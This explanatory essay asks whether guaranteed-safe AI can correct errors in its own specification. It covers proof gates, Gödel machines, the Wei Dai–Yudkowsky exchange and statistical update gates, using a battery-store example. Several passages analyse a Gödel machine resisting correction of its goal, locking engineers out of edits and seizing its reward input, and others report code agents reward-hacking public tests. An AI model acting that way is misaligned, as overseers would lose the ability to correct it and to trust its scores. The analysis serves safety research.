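# Can Guaranteed-Safe AI Correct Errors in Its Own Specification?

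## Proof gates and the assumptions they cannot check

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Testing can reveal bad behaviour but can rarely rule it out. Under these proposals, an AI system may act or accept an update only after a separate program has checked a proof that the result will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and a framework that includes several earlier research agendas.

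Proof gates are attractive because nobody has to trust the AI, or even understand it. But people still have to trust the statement that the proof establishes and the description of the world that it relies on. A proof can be correct even if either of these is wrong. The Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only by proof, has a related problem because it can adopt a new goal only if that goal is provably better by the standards of the old one. This raises the question of whether guaranteed-safe AI is also unable to repair mistakes in its own premises.

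### The parts of a proof gate

A company might store electricity in a warehouse full of lithium cells, buying it when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, with an AI system planning the charging. Cells that run too hot can catch fire, so the company would want a guarantee, before any plan runs, that the cells will stay at a safe temperature.

The guarantee needs a *specification*, a formal statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. For the store, the specification is that every cell stays at or below 60 °C. The guarantee also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The controller outputs currents and times, so somebody has to supply equations that calculate cell temperatures from a charging plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs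 and outputs, while people usually care about outcomes.

The *verifier* is the procedure that checks a proof that the system meets its specification relative to its world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The *certificate* is the checkable record that the verifier accepts. A *proof gate* is an arrangement in which nothing goes ahead unless the verifier accepts a certificate for it.

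For the store, the gate accepts a plan p when the certificate proves that m(p) ≤ L, where m(p) is the highest temperature that the model predicts under p and L is the limit. This condition does not include the real temperature, T(p).

Checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so the prover can be an untrusted AI. Provers have also become fast. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took some 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

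Two months later Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds. Three were mechanical: the code compiled, two comparison tools confirmed that it proved the intended formal statement, and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. The fourth was that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement itself, since no proof checker can tell whether a formula expresses what mathematicians mean by it.

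A proof gate also assumes that its verifier is correct. Lean relies on a small trusted program called its kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner's answer was a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee holds relative to set theory, which people still have to assume.

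Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a guarantee about a physical store or a running computer needs a world model, and its assumptions are harder to vet. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a software layer around an AI agent lets no unauthorised action through, but the proof concerns a Petri net, a formal diagram of states and the steps between them. Safety carries over to the running system only under four assumptions. Two of them depend on whoever writes the net, who has to record every operational fact on which safety depends, which for the battery store might include the age of a cell. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the dependence on assumptions explicit, describing formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

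### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. In the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that current methods cannot yet give strong quantitative assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. They also call it "fundamentally challenging" to confirm that a specification matches the effects on society that people want.

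For ordinary programs, *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) draws the line precisely. Let φ be a condition on the state s in which program P starts, and ψ a condition relating s to the state t in which P finishes. Then P is correct if, for all s and t,

φ(s) and (P takes s to t) ⟹ ψ(s, t).

Verification establishes that implication. Someone must first choose φ and ψ, and validation means checking whether they chose well. If φ covers only an easy case, the proof can succeed without covering the behaviour the user asked for.

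*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark includes 182 defective pairings of an English requirement with a contract in the verification language Dafny, and all 182 pass verification. The benchmark requires this by design, so the figure does not estimate how often such errors happen, but it does show that a verifier offers no protection against them.

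A misstatement is less dangerous when it makes the theorem false, because no proof of it will pass a sound checker and the mistake will come to light. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The empty-list mistake is more likely to go unnoticed because it makes the proof easier. Reading the statement is the obvious defence, but this gets harder as the statement and its definitions get longer. According to the same post, AI agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's writer had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups.

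Tools can take over some of this reading. In the method of Amster and colleagues, one AI model translates the formal statement into plain English without access to the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. On the Dafny set, this method scored 93.1%, averaged over faithful and defective contracts, against 84.0% for a single model given both the formal statement and the requirement. But the method checks the specification only against the *written* requirement. If the battery operator wrote "keep cells at or below 60 °C", a formal version that matches this perfectly is still wrong if some cells cannot withstand 60 °C. *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes that a user's intent exists only in the user's head, but the battery operator may not know the right limit.

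### Gates on actions and gates on updates

An *action gate* is a proof gate on what a system does. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an AI agent must supply a proof for each software call it requests, or the call does not run. Blocking a call may make the task fail, but the safety guarantee still holds under the stated assumptions. A similar device, the shield, keeps agents that learn by trial and error from executing unsafe actions. The usual shielding guarantees also depend on a world model because, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, they require knowledge of all safety-relevant dynamics.

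An *update gate* is a proof gate on changes to the system itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader class of automated gates, including tests and reward models, and represents each as a function V(p, q) that returns 1 if agent q may replace agent p and 0 otherwise. Let J(p) be the true quality of agent p, which may be impossible to compute. The gate is sound if V(p, q) = 1 only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it approves every such improvement. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), which describes the same tension in terms of rates, harmful changes accumulate if the gate accepts too many of them, and the system stops improving if the gate accepts too few good ones.

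With only an action gate, an engineer can correct the temperature limit by changing a number in a file, without the gate's approval. If an update gate also covers the limit, the correction has to pass a proof, and the premises of that proof may include the mistake being corrected.

A specification can be a constraint on behaviour or a goal to maximise. "Stay at or below 60 °C" is a constraint, and once a plan meets it, no other plan can satisfy it better. With a goal such as "Earn as much as possible", there is always a better plan to look for. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded goals from safety specifications so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, which should relieve the pressure to optimise. This helps less if a maximiser still does the planning within the constraint. Where faster charging earns more and makes more heat, the most profitable plans will run close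 to the limit, and these are the plans that will be dangerous if the limit is too high.

### One battery store, two errors

Now suppose some of the cells have aged. New cells are safe up to 60 °C, but aged cells are unsafe above 50 °C, and nobody has changed the limit. This is a *specification error*, which means the formal statement differs from what people need or intend. Suppose also that the model understates the temperature of aged cells by 8 °C, perhaps because engineers fitted it to new cells. This is a *world-model error*, which means the model's predictions differ from what happens.

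Either error alone can let a dangerous plan pass. With the old limit of 60 °C and a correct model, the gate accepts a plan that takes aged cells to 58 °C. With the right limit and the faulty model, it accepts a plan that is predicted to peak at 49 °C but takes the cells to 57 °C. In both cases, the verifier correctly accepts a valid certificate.

More generally, if the model understates the temperature by b degrees, then m(p) = T(p) − b, and the gate can accept any plan for which T(p) ≤ L + b. For aged cells:

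| What is wrong | Limit L | Understatement b | Hottest real temperature that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 °C | 0 °C | 50 °C |
| Specification | 60 °C | 0 °C | 60 °C |
| World model | 50 °C | 8 °C | 58 °C |
| Both | 60 °C | 8 °C | 68 °C |

Errors can also cancel. A limit of 42 °C combined with the faulty model would protect aged cells exactly, since 42 + 8 = 50. For new cells, whose temperature the model predicts correctly, the same limit would block every harmless plan that peaks between 42 °C and 60 °C. Over-strict errors like this cost money and reduce service, and operators tend to hear about them quickly, whereas a gate that passes dangerous plans may draw no complaints until there is a fire. Tests can miss over-strictness too. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification that passed all its positive and negative tests but accepted none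 of the inputs that the task required.

A thermometer can detect only one of the store's two errors. It exposes the faulty model the first time a plan with a predicted peak of 49 °C produces 57 °C. It can't expose the faulty limit, because when the model predicts 58 °C, the thermometer reads 58 °C. To learn that 58 °C is too hot, somebody needs a failed cell, a laboratory test or some knowledge of how batteries age.

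### Lock-in

*Lock-in* occurs when no change that the system will accept can repair an error in its specification or world model. The store's limit is locked in if it can be changed only through an update gate that requires proof that revenue will not fall, because a limit of 50 °C rules out profitable plans that 60 °C allows. If the system accepts an engineer's edit, the limit is not locked in. Whether a design has lock-in, and how badly, depends on four questions.

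Designers often have good reason to fix safety definitions in advance. *MAGS* (2026), a method in which AI agents write programs with safety proofs, freezes its definitions before any proving starts so that the agents cannot weaken one to get a program through. The definitions first go through an audit and a test in which three safe programs must verify and three unsafe ones must fail. Any mistake that the audit and the test miss is then frozen along with the rest of the definitions.

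A system can correct an error only if evidence of the error can reach the part that is wrong. The thermometer doesn't help if the model takes in no new data, or if the sensors are only on new cells. Even a system that revises its model from temperature readings may have no way to use evidence about ageing to change the limit.

An *amendment* is a change to the specification or world model made by people with the authority to make it, such as the store's engineer or a regulator that meets twice a year. A design that cannot repair itself can still be acceptable if such people exist, learn of the problem in time and can get their change into the running system.

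The verifier has no reason to resist or steer the change, because it will check plans against 50 °C the same way it checks them against 60 °C. A planner that maximises revenue does have a reason, since it could earn less under the lower limit. If it also chooses which temperature logs the engineers receive, it could use that control to keep the old limit in place.

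## The Gödel machine, which judges new goals by its old ones

The Gödel machine's update gate covers its whole program, including its goal. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. Moser and colleagues classify the design as a proof-carrying gate. Some later systems replace the proof with a benchmark. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine does this.

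### How the machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. Bas Steunebrink, who was working on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, called them Solver and Searcher in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Solver does the useful work, such as planning when the batteries charge, and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. Searcher looks for improvements to Solver and to itself.

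A utility function defines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's typical example is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. E_μ is an average over what the environment might do, weighted by a probability distribution μ. The machine isn't given μ, only a set M of possible distributions that contains it. Designers can choose a different function, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can state it formally.

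Everything that Searcher can prove starts from axioms in the initial software. Schmidhuber lists six kinds.

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example for the battery store |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the computer's memory changes from one step to the next | The effect of each processor instruction |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the costs of actions and computation | A normal day's trade is worth 10 |
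| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | How charging currents affect thermometer readings |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols | Rules for calculating expected revenue |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start | The original charging program |
| Utility | The overall goal | Total revenue, less a penalty for any temperature above 60 °C |

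The environment axioms serve as a world model. The utility axioms, together with the reward axioms they depend on, serve as a specification, though they set a goal to maximise, not just a limit to respect.

Searcher tests programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. Each program starts with a probability, usually higher for shorter programs. In successive rounds, Searcher runs more programs for longer, giving each a share of time in proportion to its probability. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording an observation of the machine's memory. Every line is therefore either an accepted starting point or follows from earlier ones, which makes checking the proof trivial. But the code that enforces these limits is part of the initial software, so the machine can rewrite it too.

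Searcher needs a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a *target theorem*. Let switchprog be a program that would carry out some proposed rewrite, and let switchbit be a single bit of memory, initially 0, that triggers it. The target theorem for a rewrite at time t₁ is

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". So the left side is the utility of making the rewrite at t₁, and the right side is the utility of carrying on with the present software.

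The instruction check() tests whether the last line of the current proof has the form of a target theorem. If it does and enough time remains before t₁, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. No other instruction can do this. Switchprog may then overwrite nearly everything, including the axioms, the utility function and Searcher.

By the *global optimality theorem*, a proof of the target theorem establishes that making this rewrite now is worth more than waiting for another. An ordinary self-improving program might take the first small gain it finds and miss a larger one. But when a Gödel machine keeps its present software, it also keeps searching, so the right side of the inequality already counts any better rewrite that Searcher would find later.

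The theorem takes the utility function as given, so it cannot show that the function is the right one. It also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. A machine with sufficiently strong axioms can't establish this for itself, because no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (Inconsistent theories are the exception, since they can prove anything.) Consistent axioms can also be false. If they understate the temperature of aged cells by 8 °C, the machine can prove a rewrite optimal that will overheat the cells.

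### Changing the axioms and the goal

In Schmidhuber's paper, the machine can change both its axioms and its goal. For example, it might replace or extend its axioms with theorems derivable from the original ones. This can make later proofs much shorter, but it adds no new information, since anything that follows from the new axioms already followed from the old. The machine could in principle drop a false axiom this way, but the old axioms imply that the false one is true, so they give no reason to drop it except to save time or memory.

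The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the new one is "provably better according to the old ones", meaning the values in force before the change. Schmidhuber has a good reason for this rule, since it stops the machine from adopting a "bogus" utility function just because that function promises huge rewards. Unfortunately, a correction to a flawed utility function must also be provably better according to the flawed one.

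Suppose a Gödel machine runs the battery store for 1,000 days. Its utility function assigns 10 to each day's trade and penalises only temperatures above 60 °C. The engineers then discover that aged cells are unsafe above 50 °C and propose a corrected function that also penalises those temperatures. A machine with the corrected function would give up the hottest and most profitable charging plans, which would reduce the value of each day's trade by 2.

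The old function scores what the machine would do after the change:

- keep the old function: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000
- adopt the corrected function: 1,000 × (10 − 2) = 8,000

The target theorem would have to state that 8,000 > 10,000. Axioms that imply these figures can't also prove that statement unless they are inconsistent, so the machine rejects the correction. If the corrected function deducts 5 for every day on which aged cells exceed 50 °C, the old behaviour scores 5,000 under it and the new behaviour scores 8,000, so the change would pass easily. But the machine evaluates changes with the old function until it has adopted the corrected one.

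The old function might still count some of the harm. Suppose a fire would close the store permanently, that hot plans carry the same risk of fire every day, and that cooler plans carry none. Once the total risk over 1,000 days passes about 37%, the hot plans are worth less than 8,000 in expected trade. A machine that could learn and prove this would rewrite its charging program to keep the cells cooler, without changing its goal. At a total risk of 20%, it would keep charging hot, because the function counts lost trade but not injured firefighters.

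If a correction leaves the score under the old function unchanged, the strict inequality rules it out, since 10,000 is not greater than 10,000. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any change that provably does not lower the score. That would allow the correction, but it would also allow any harmful change that leaves the score unchanged.

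The Gödel machine may fail to adopt a correction even when it is an improvement by the machine's old utility function. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long.

### What people and sensors can still change

The machine can still learn, because its environment axioms can specify only the set M rather than one fixed world. M is the machine's *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds or goals that a learning system can consider. It can be very broad, and Schmidhuber suggests that it might contain every distribution that a computer could calculate from the history so far. The machine may even rewrite Solver to carry out experiments, if it can prove that what it expects to learn justifies them.

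The machine can therefore correct the store's world-model error if M includes worlds in which aged cells run 8 °C hotter than new ones. Thermometer readings will make those worlds more probable, which will change the machine's expected utilities without a new axiom. If M contains only worlds in which all cells behave like new ones, the readings cannot correct the error.

The goal can also be open to outside influence. Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up rewards that arrive as inputs. If the store's operator enters a daily score, the operator can start giving 10 for cool days and 5 for hot ones. Cool plans are then worth more, even though the function hasn't changed and nothing has had to pass the gate.

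This arrangement gives the machine a reason to take over the input. If it can enter the scores itself, it can charge hot and collect 10 every day. Schmidhuber's paper describes an extreme case in which the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" as fast as possible. To do so, the machine may delete most of its software, including Searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but they matter a good deal to the operator, because a machine without Searcher will never approve another change.

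Other researchers took this problem, known as wireheading, more seriously. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard (2012) reports an argument by Daniel Dewey that reward-driven agents will alter their environments to collect reward without doing what their designers intended, and one by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that such agents will tamper with their own observations. Yampolskiy concluded in a 2013 survey that wireheading was still unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the environment instead of over its observations alone, and his examples show that this can remove the incentive to falsify observations. In a Gödel machine, however, it would also prevent people from changing the goal by sending different rewards.

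Engineers might try to bypass the gate and overwrite the utility function in memory. The machine's design has no special provision for this, and the machine has a reason under the old function to prevent it. If the machine can predict the edit, a rewrite that locks the engineers out is worth up to 2,000 by the old function, and proving that gain would prove a target theorem.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a related self-improving program differently, with the axioms and utility function as read-only data supplied from outside. The program can neither corrupt nor repair its goal, so any correction has to come from whoever supplies the data.

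### When an observation contradicts an axiom

So far the danger has been a gate that refuses good changes. A false axiom can also lead to a gate that accepts anything.

The trouble comes from the way the machine takes in observations. An instruction called state2theorem reads part of the memory, which may hold a sensor reading, and adds its contents to the current proof as a theorem, without having to derive them from the axioms. Schmidhuber justifies this by arguing that the computation has already shown the theorem to be true.

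Now suppose the engineers wrote the faulty temperature model as a deterministic axiom, which implies that under a certain plan the thermometer on an aged cell *will* read 49 °C at noon. At noon it reads 57 °C. The machine can then prove both that the reading is 49 °C and that it is not.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies any statement B. If the first claim is A, then "A or B" follows from it, and since not-A is also a theorem, B follows too. B can be the target theorem for any rewrite, such as one that removes the temperature penalty or erases the charging program. The proof takes only a few more lines, and check() will accept it because check() tests only the form of the last line and the time remaining. The machine then makes whichever such rewrite Searcher reaches first. The optimality theorem does not prevent this, because one of its two conditions has failed.

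A direct edit by the engineers could have the same effect. The hardware axioms describe how memory changes, and if they don't allow for outside edits, they will imply that the old utility function is still in place. When the machine reads the memory and finds the new one, that observation will contradict the axioms. Designers who want to correct the machine by hand would need to allow for such edits in its axioms from the start.

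The wrong limit of 60 °C can't cause this kind of failure, because it is part of the utility axioms. Those axioms define what the machine maximises, so no thermometer reading can contradict them.

Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some consistency problems, because a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without producing a contradiction. If the axiom gives a 99.9% chance that the reading will be close to 49 °C, a reading of 57 °C is merely unlikely. This avoids a contradiction that would let any rewrite pass, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine learns. Suppose that in every world in M, such misses are independent and each has a probability of 0.1%. Ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the machine would still predict 49 °C for the next day. It can learn from the misses only if M includes a world in which the cells run hotter.

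Another option is to change the logic. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, posted to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) called it desirable for safety that an AI's reasoning be paraconsistent, meaning that one contradiction does not allow it to prove everything. That would limit the damage from a false axiom, but the machine would still need a way to work out which axiom to give up.

### The exchange between Wei Dai and Yudkowsky

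The same mailing-list thread contains an early, direct statement of the lock-in problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had started with a narrower worry about how a Gödel machine could ever replace its own verifier. The machine seemed to need a proof that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's results, is an obstacle to such a proof. It implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

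Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought this required too much. He argued that a new prover is meant to be faster, so the machine needs to show only that it proves exactly what the old one does. Yudkowsky replied on 21 October that a faster version isn't necessarily an improvement. If a machine's program keeps pressing a button that delivers an electric shock, running it twice as fast gives twice as many shocks.

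Yudkowsky suggested a separate test for rewrites of the verifier: a proof that the new verifier accepts only what the old one would have accepted. Rewrites of the rest of the machine would still need a proof of higher expected utility. He acknowledged that the machine would need some permanently fixed parts, such as the interface between the verifier and everything else, and that the unformalised argument might contain "some catastrophic flaw".

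The suggestion keeps the verifier from becoming more permissive, but it does little for a machine with wrong axioms. A new verifier that drops a false axiom could pass, since it would accept fewer proofs, but one that adds a true axiom the old verifier lacked could not. A verifier that accepts no proofs would also pass, and would end all further improvement. The original rule would still apply to the utility function.

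Wei Dai answered that the separation was unnecessary because a careful choice of axioms could achieve the same result. More broadly, Wei Dai objected that the axioms might have bugs "which the AI would not be able to fix", and that the utility function might be "defined carelessly". Wei Dai could not see how anyone could safely define a utility function for a general AI. Yudkowsky replied the next day, 22 October: "That's the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell, isn't it?" Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI that is reliably good for people. Yudkowsky added that it was hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for leaving the problem out, unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine.

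The narrower worry about verifiers led to its own line of research. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed technical ways for an agent to approve a successor much like itself despite Löb's theorem, but conceded that these only partially addressed the underlying puzzles. Even a complete solution would not answer Wei Dai's objection, because an agent that could trust its successors perfectly would still give them the same carelessly specified utility function.

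Schmidhuber later raised much the same objection. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) are sceptical about the safety of systems that prove their changes correct according to an initial utility function, and ask "what if this utility function itself is flawed?" They propose teaching a system gradually and testing its understanding as it grows. In *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, Kumar (2016) describes such a system's changes as small and reversible, kept or dropped according to experience. Even in this design, the system cannot delete the basic drives that its designers give it.

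## Self-improving agents that accept updates by proof or test

The Gödel machine needs a proof for every change, and engineers can rarely supply one for systems built on large language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool seems useful, but depending on the model's training and the task, it may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Researchers have therefore built gates that rely on statistical tests, benchmarks or AI reviewers instead. These gates can accept useful changes that nobody could prove to be improvements, but they can accept a correction to the goal only if it counts as an improvement on their measure.

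### What an automatic gate can guarantee

Moser and colleagues treat agents as computer programs. They call the gate V(p, q) a *certifier* and require it always to halt and output 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). They state in Theorem 1 that no certifier can be both sound and complete for all programs, so none can accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. Let J(p) = 1 if program p, given the input 0, eventually halts and outputs 1, and let J(p) = 0 otherwise. Take a program p that outputs 0, so that any program with J = 1 is an improvement on it. For any certifier V, there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

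1. Run V(p, q).
2. If the result is 1, output 0.
3. If the result is 0, output 1.

Program q has to use its own code in step 1. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. It follows that

J(q) = 1 − V(p, q).

If the certifier accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the certifier is unsound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the certifier is incomplete.

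Theorem 2 also rules out a gate that only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. This holds even if the gate can read the code of the program that generates the list, because that program can propose a candidate whose behaviour depends on which proposal the gate returns.

Randomness doesn't help either (Proposition 1). Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. An ordinary program could simulate every sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which is impossible by Theorem 1. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct but doesn't eliminate it.

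These are worst-case results about gates that must handle every possible program. They don't show that ordinary updates often behave like q, or that self-improvement is impossible. A gate can also stay sound by rejecting good updates. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that demands proofs must reject infinitely many improvements under this J. A computer can list every provable improvement by searching through all possible proofs, but no computer can list every true improvement, because establishing that J(p) = 0 may require showing that p never halts.

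Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves a similar result for safety. No algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying program that is safe now, whether its next change will keep it safe. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep an automatic safety certificate. This is too strong as advice to engineers, because a gate can still reject any change that lacks a safety proof. The system would miss some safe changes but could keep changing.

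All these theorems take the standard as given, whereas a real proof gate can prove improvement only according to a formula that people wrote. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always halts with an answer.

### A rising score and a falling true score

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what the gate measures. Let J_T(p) = 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate checks a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It returns the first proposal that improves J_T, or reports that there is none. By Theorem 3, this gate returns only proposals that improve J_T, and it always returns one if the proposals that arrive in time include one.

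The troublesome program q no longer works, because running the gate inside itself would take more than T steps. The gate can take up to T steps on each proposal, so q would run out of time and score 0.

The guarantee now concerns J_T, however, and J_T can rise while J falls. Suppose the battery store tests its planning program on six kinds of trading day. The benchmark counts the days for which the program finds a good charging plan within a minute. The operator would happily wait an hour, so the true score counts every day for which the program eventually finds a good plan. Proposition 2 describes a series of updates like this:

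| Version | Solved within a minute | Solved slowly | Never solved | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program fast on one kind of day and breaks it on another. The gate accepts all three updates, and each decision is correct by the benchmark. In general, for n = 2k tasks, version pᵢ solves i tasks quickly and n − 2i slowly, and fails on the remaining i. Its benchmark score is therefore i and its true score is n − i. Over k updates, the benchmark score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

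The chain involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues built it by hand, so it proves that a fixed score can permit this kind of drift, but not how often it happens. They suggest periodically rerunning the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the slow successes the program has lost. This works because the two scores differ in their time limit. But if the benchmark had the wrong temperature limit, a longer run would repeat the mistake.

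In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, AI agents repeatedly revised programs using a public set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set of more realistic tasks hidden. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench, which concerns code for graphics processors, the public score improved but the hidden score did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. These figures include cases where the hidden score stayed the same, so they don't show that most revisions did harm. Such cases became more common with repetition, rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Prompting agents to criticise their own work lowered the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings, but it gave no consistent reduction on ALE-Bench and sometimes raised the rate.

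A series of apparent improvements can also damage a system's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a learner that fits polynomials to data and moves to a higher degree whenever this improves its score. With no cap on the degree, the learner can end up with a family of curves so flexible that no fixed amount of data guarantees good predictions. They propose accepting a change only if it beats the current version on separate validation data by a set margin and stays under a cap on complexity. They prove that true error then falls with accepted changes, provided all the data come from one unchanging distribution. The battery store would break that condition if its validation data came from new cells and its cells then aged.

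### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence. Their Statistical Gödel Machine runs the current and proposed versions on matched trials and records the difference in each. The simplest of its certificates is a lower bound on the true average gain:

LCB = μ̂ − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Here μ̂ is the average gain observed over n trials, every difference lies between a and b, and δ is the probability of error the designers will tolerate. The gate accepts the change if LCB is above zero. Suppose differences range from −1 to 1, the observed gain is 0.1 and δ is 2.5%. After 500 trials the bound is about −0.02, so the gate rejects the change. If the average is still 0.1 after 1,000 trials, the bound is about +0.01 and the gate accepts it.

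A system that keeps testing changes will eventually get lucky with a useless one. If each test had a 5% chance of passing a useless change, 40 independent tests would pass at least one such change with a probability of 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore set a risk budget for the whole series of updates, which they call a trajectory. One of their schedules gives the kth confirmation test an error allowance of

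δₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

If the total error probability is capped at 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the system runs. So the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%, if the trials satisfy the statistical assumptions.

A statistical gate depends on the people who set up its comparisons as well as on its mathematics. The first version of the paper reported that the gate had certified a gain of 5.51 percentage points on the image-classification benchmark CIFAR-100. A 2026 revision explains that this figure came from a different baseline comparison, and that 30 matched pairs give a gain of 1.54 points. The revision also no longer counts two other reported successes as certified, because the bounds in their graphs don't support acceptance.

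The revision adds a controlled test in which the system adjusts a method for calculating integrals. A system that screened changes only briefly accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and had a final success rate of 77.66%, compared with 75.82% for brief screening, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler method that tested each change at a fixed level, with no lifetime budget, also accepted no harmful changes, and it did slightly better with fewer evaluations. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even brief screening let no harmful changes through.

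In a second set of simulations, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, but it also blocked many useful changes. In one setting with small gains, the system accepted 0.32 beneficial changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the gate with no lifetime budget.

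The shrinking allowance makes later improvements harder to adopt. In the same simulations, a change that wins 55% of its comparisons has a 23.6% chance of passing the first confirmation test, a 4.6% chance of passing the tenth, and a 1.0% chance of passing the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate of this kind will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever, when every test uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons. They note that other ways of gathering evidence may avoid this limit.

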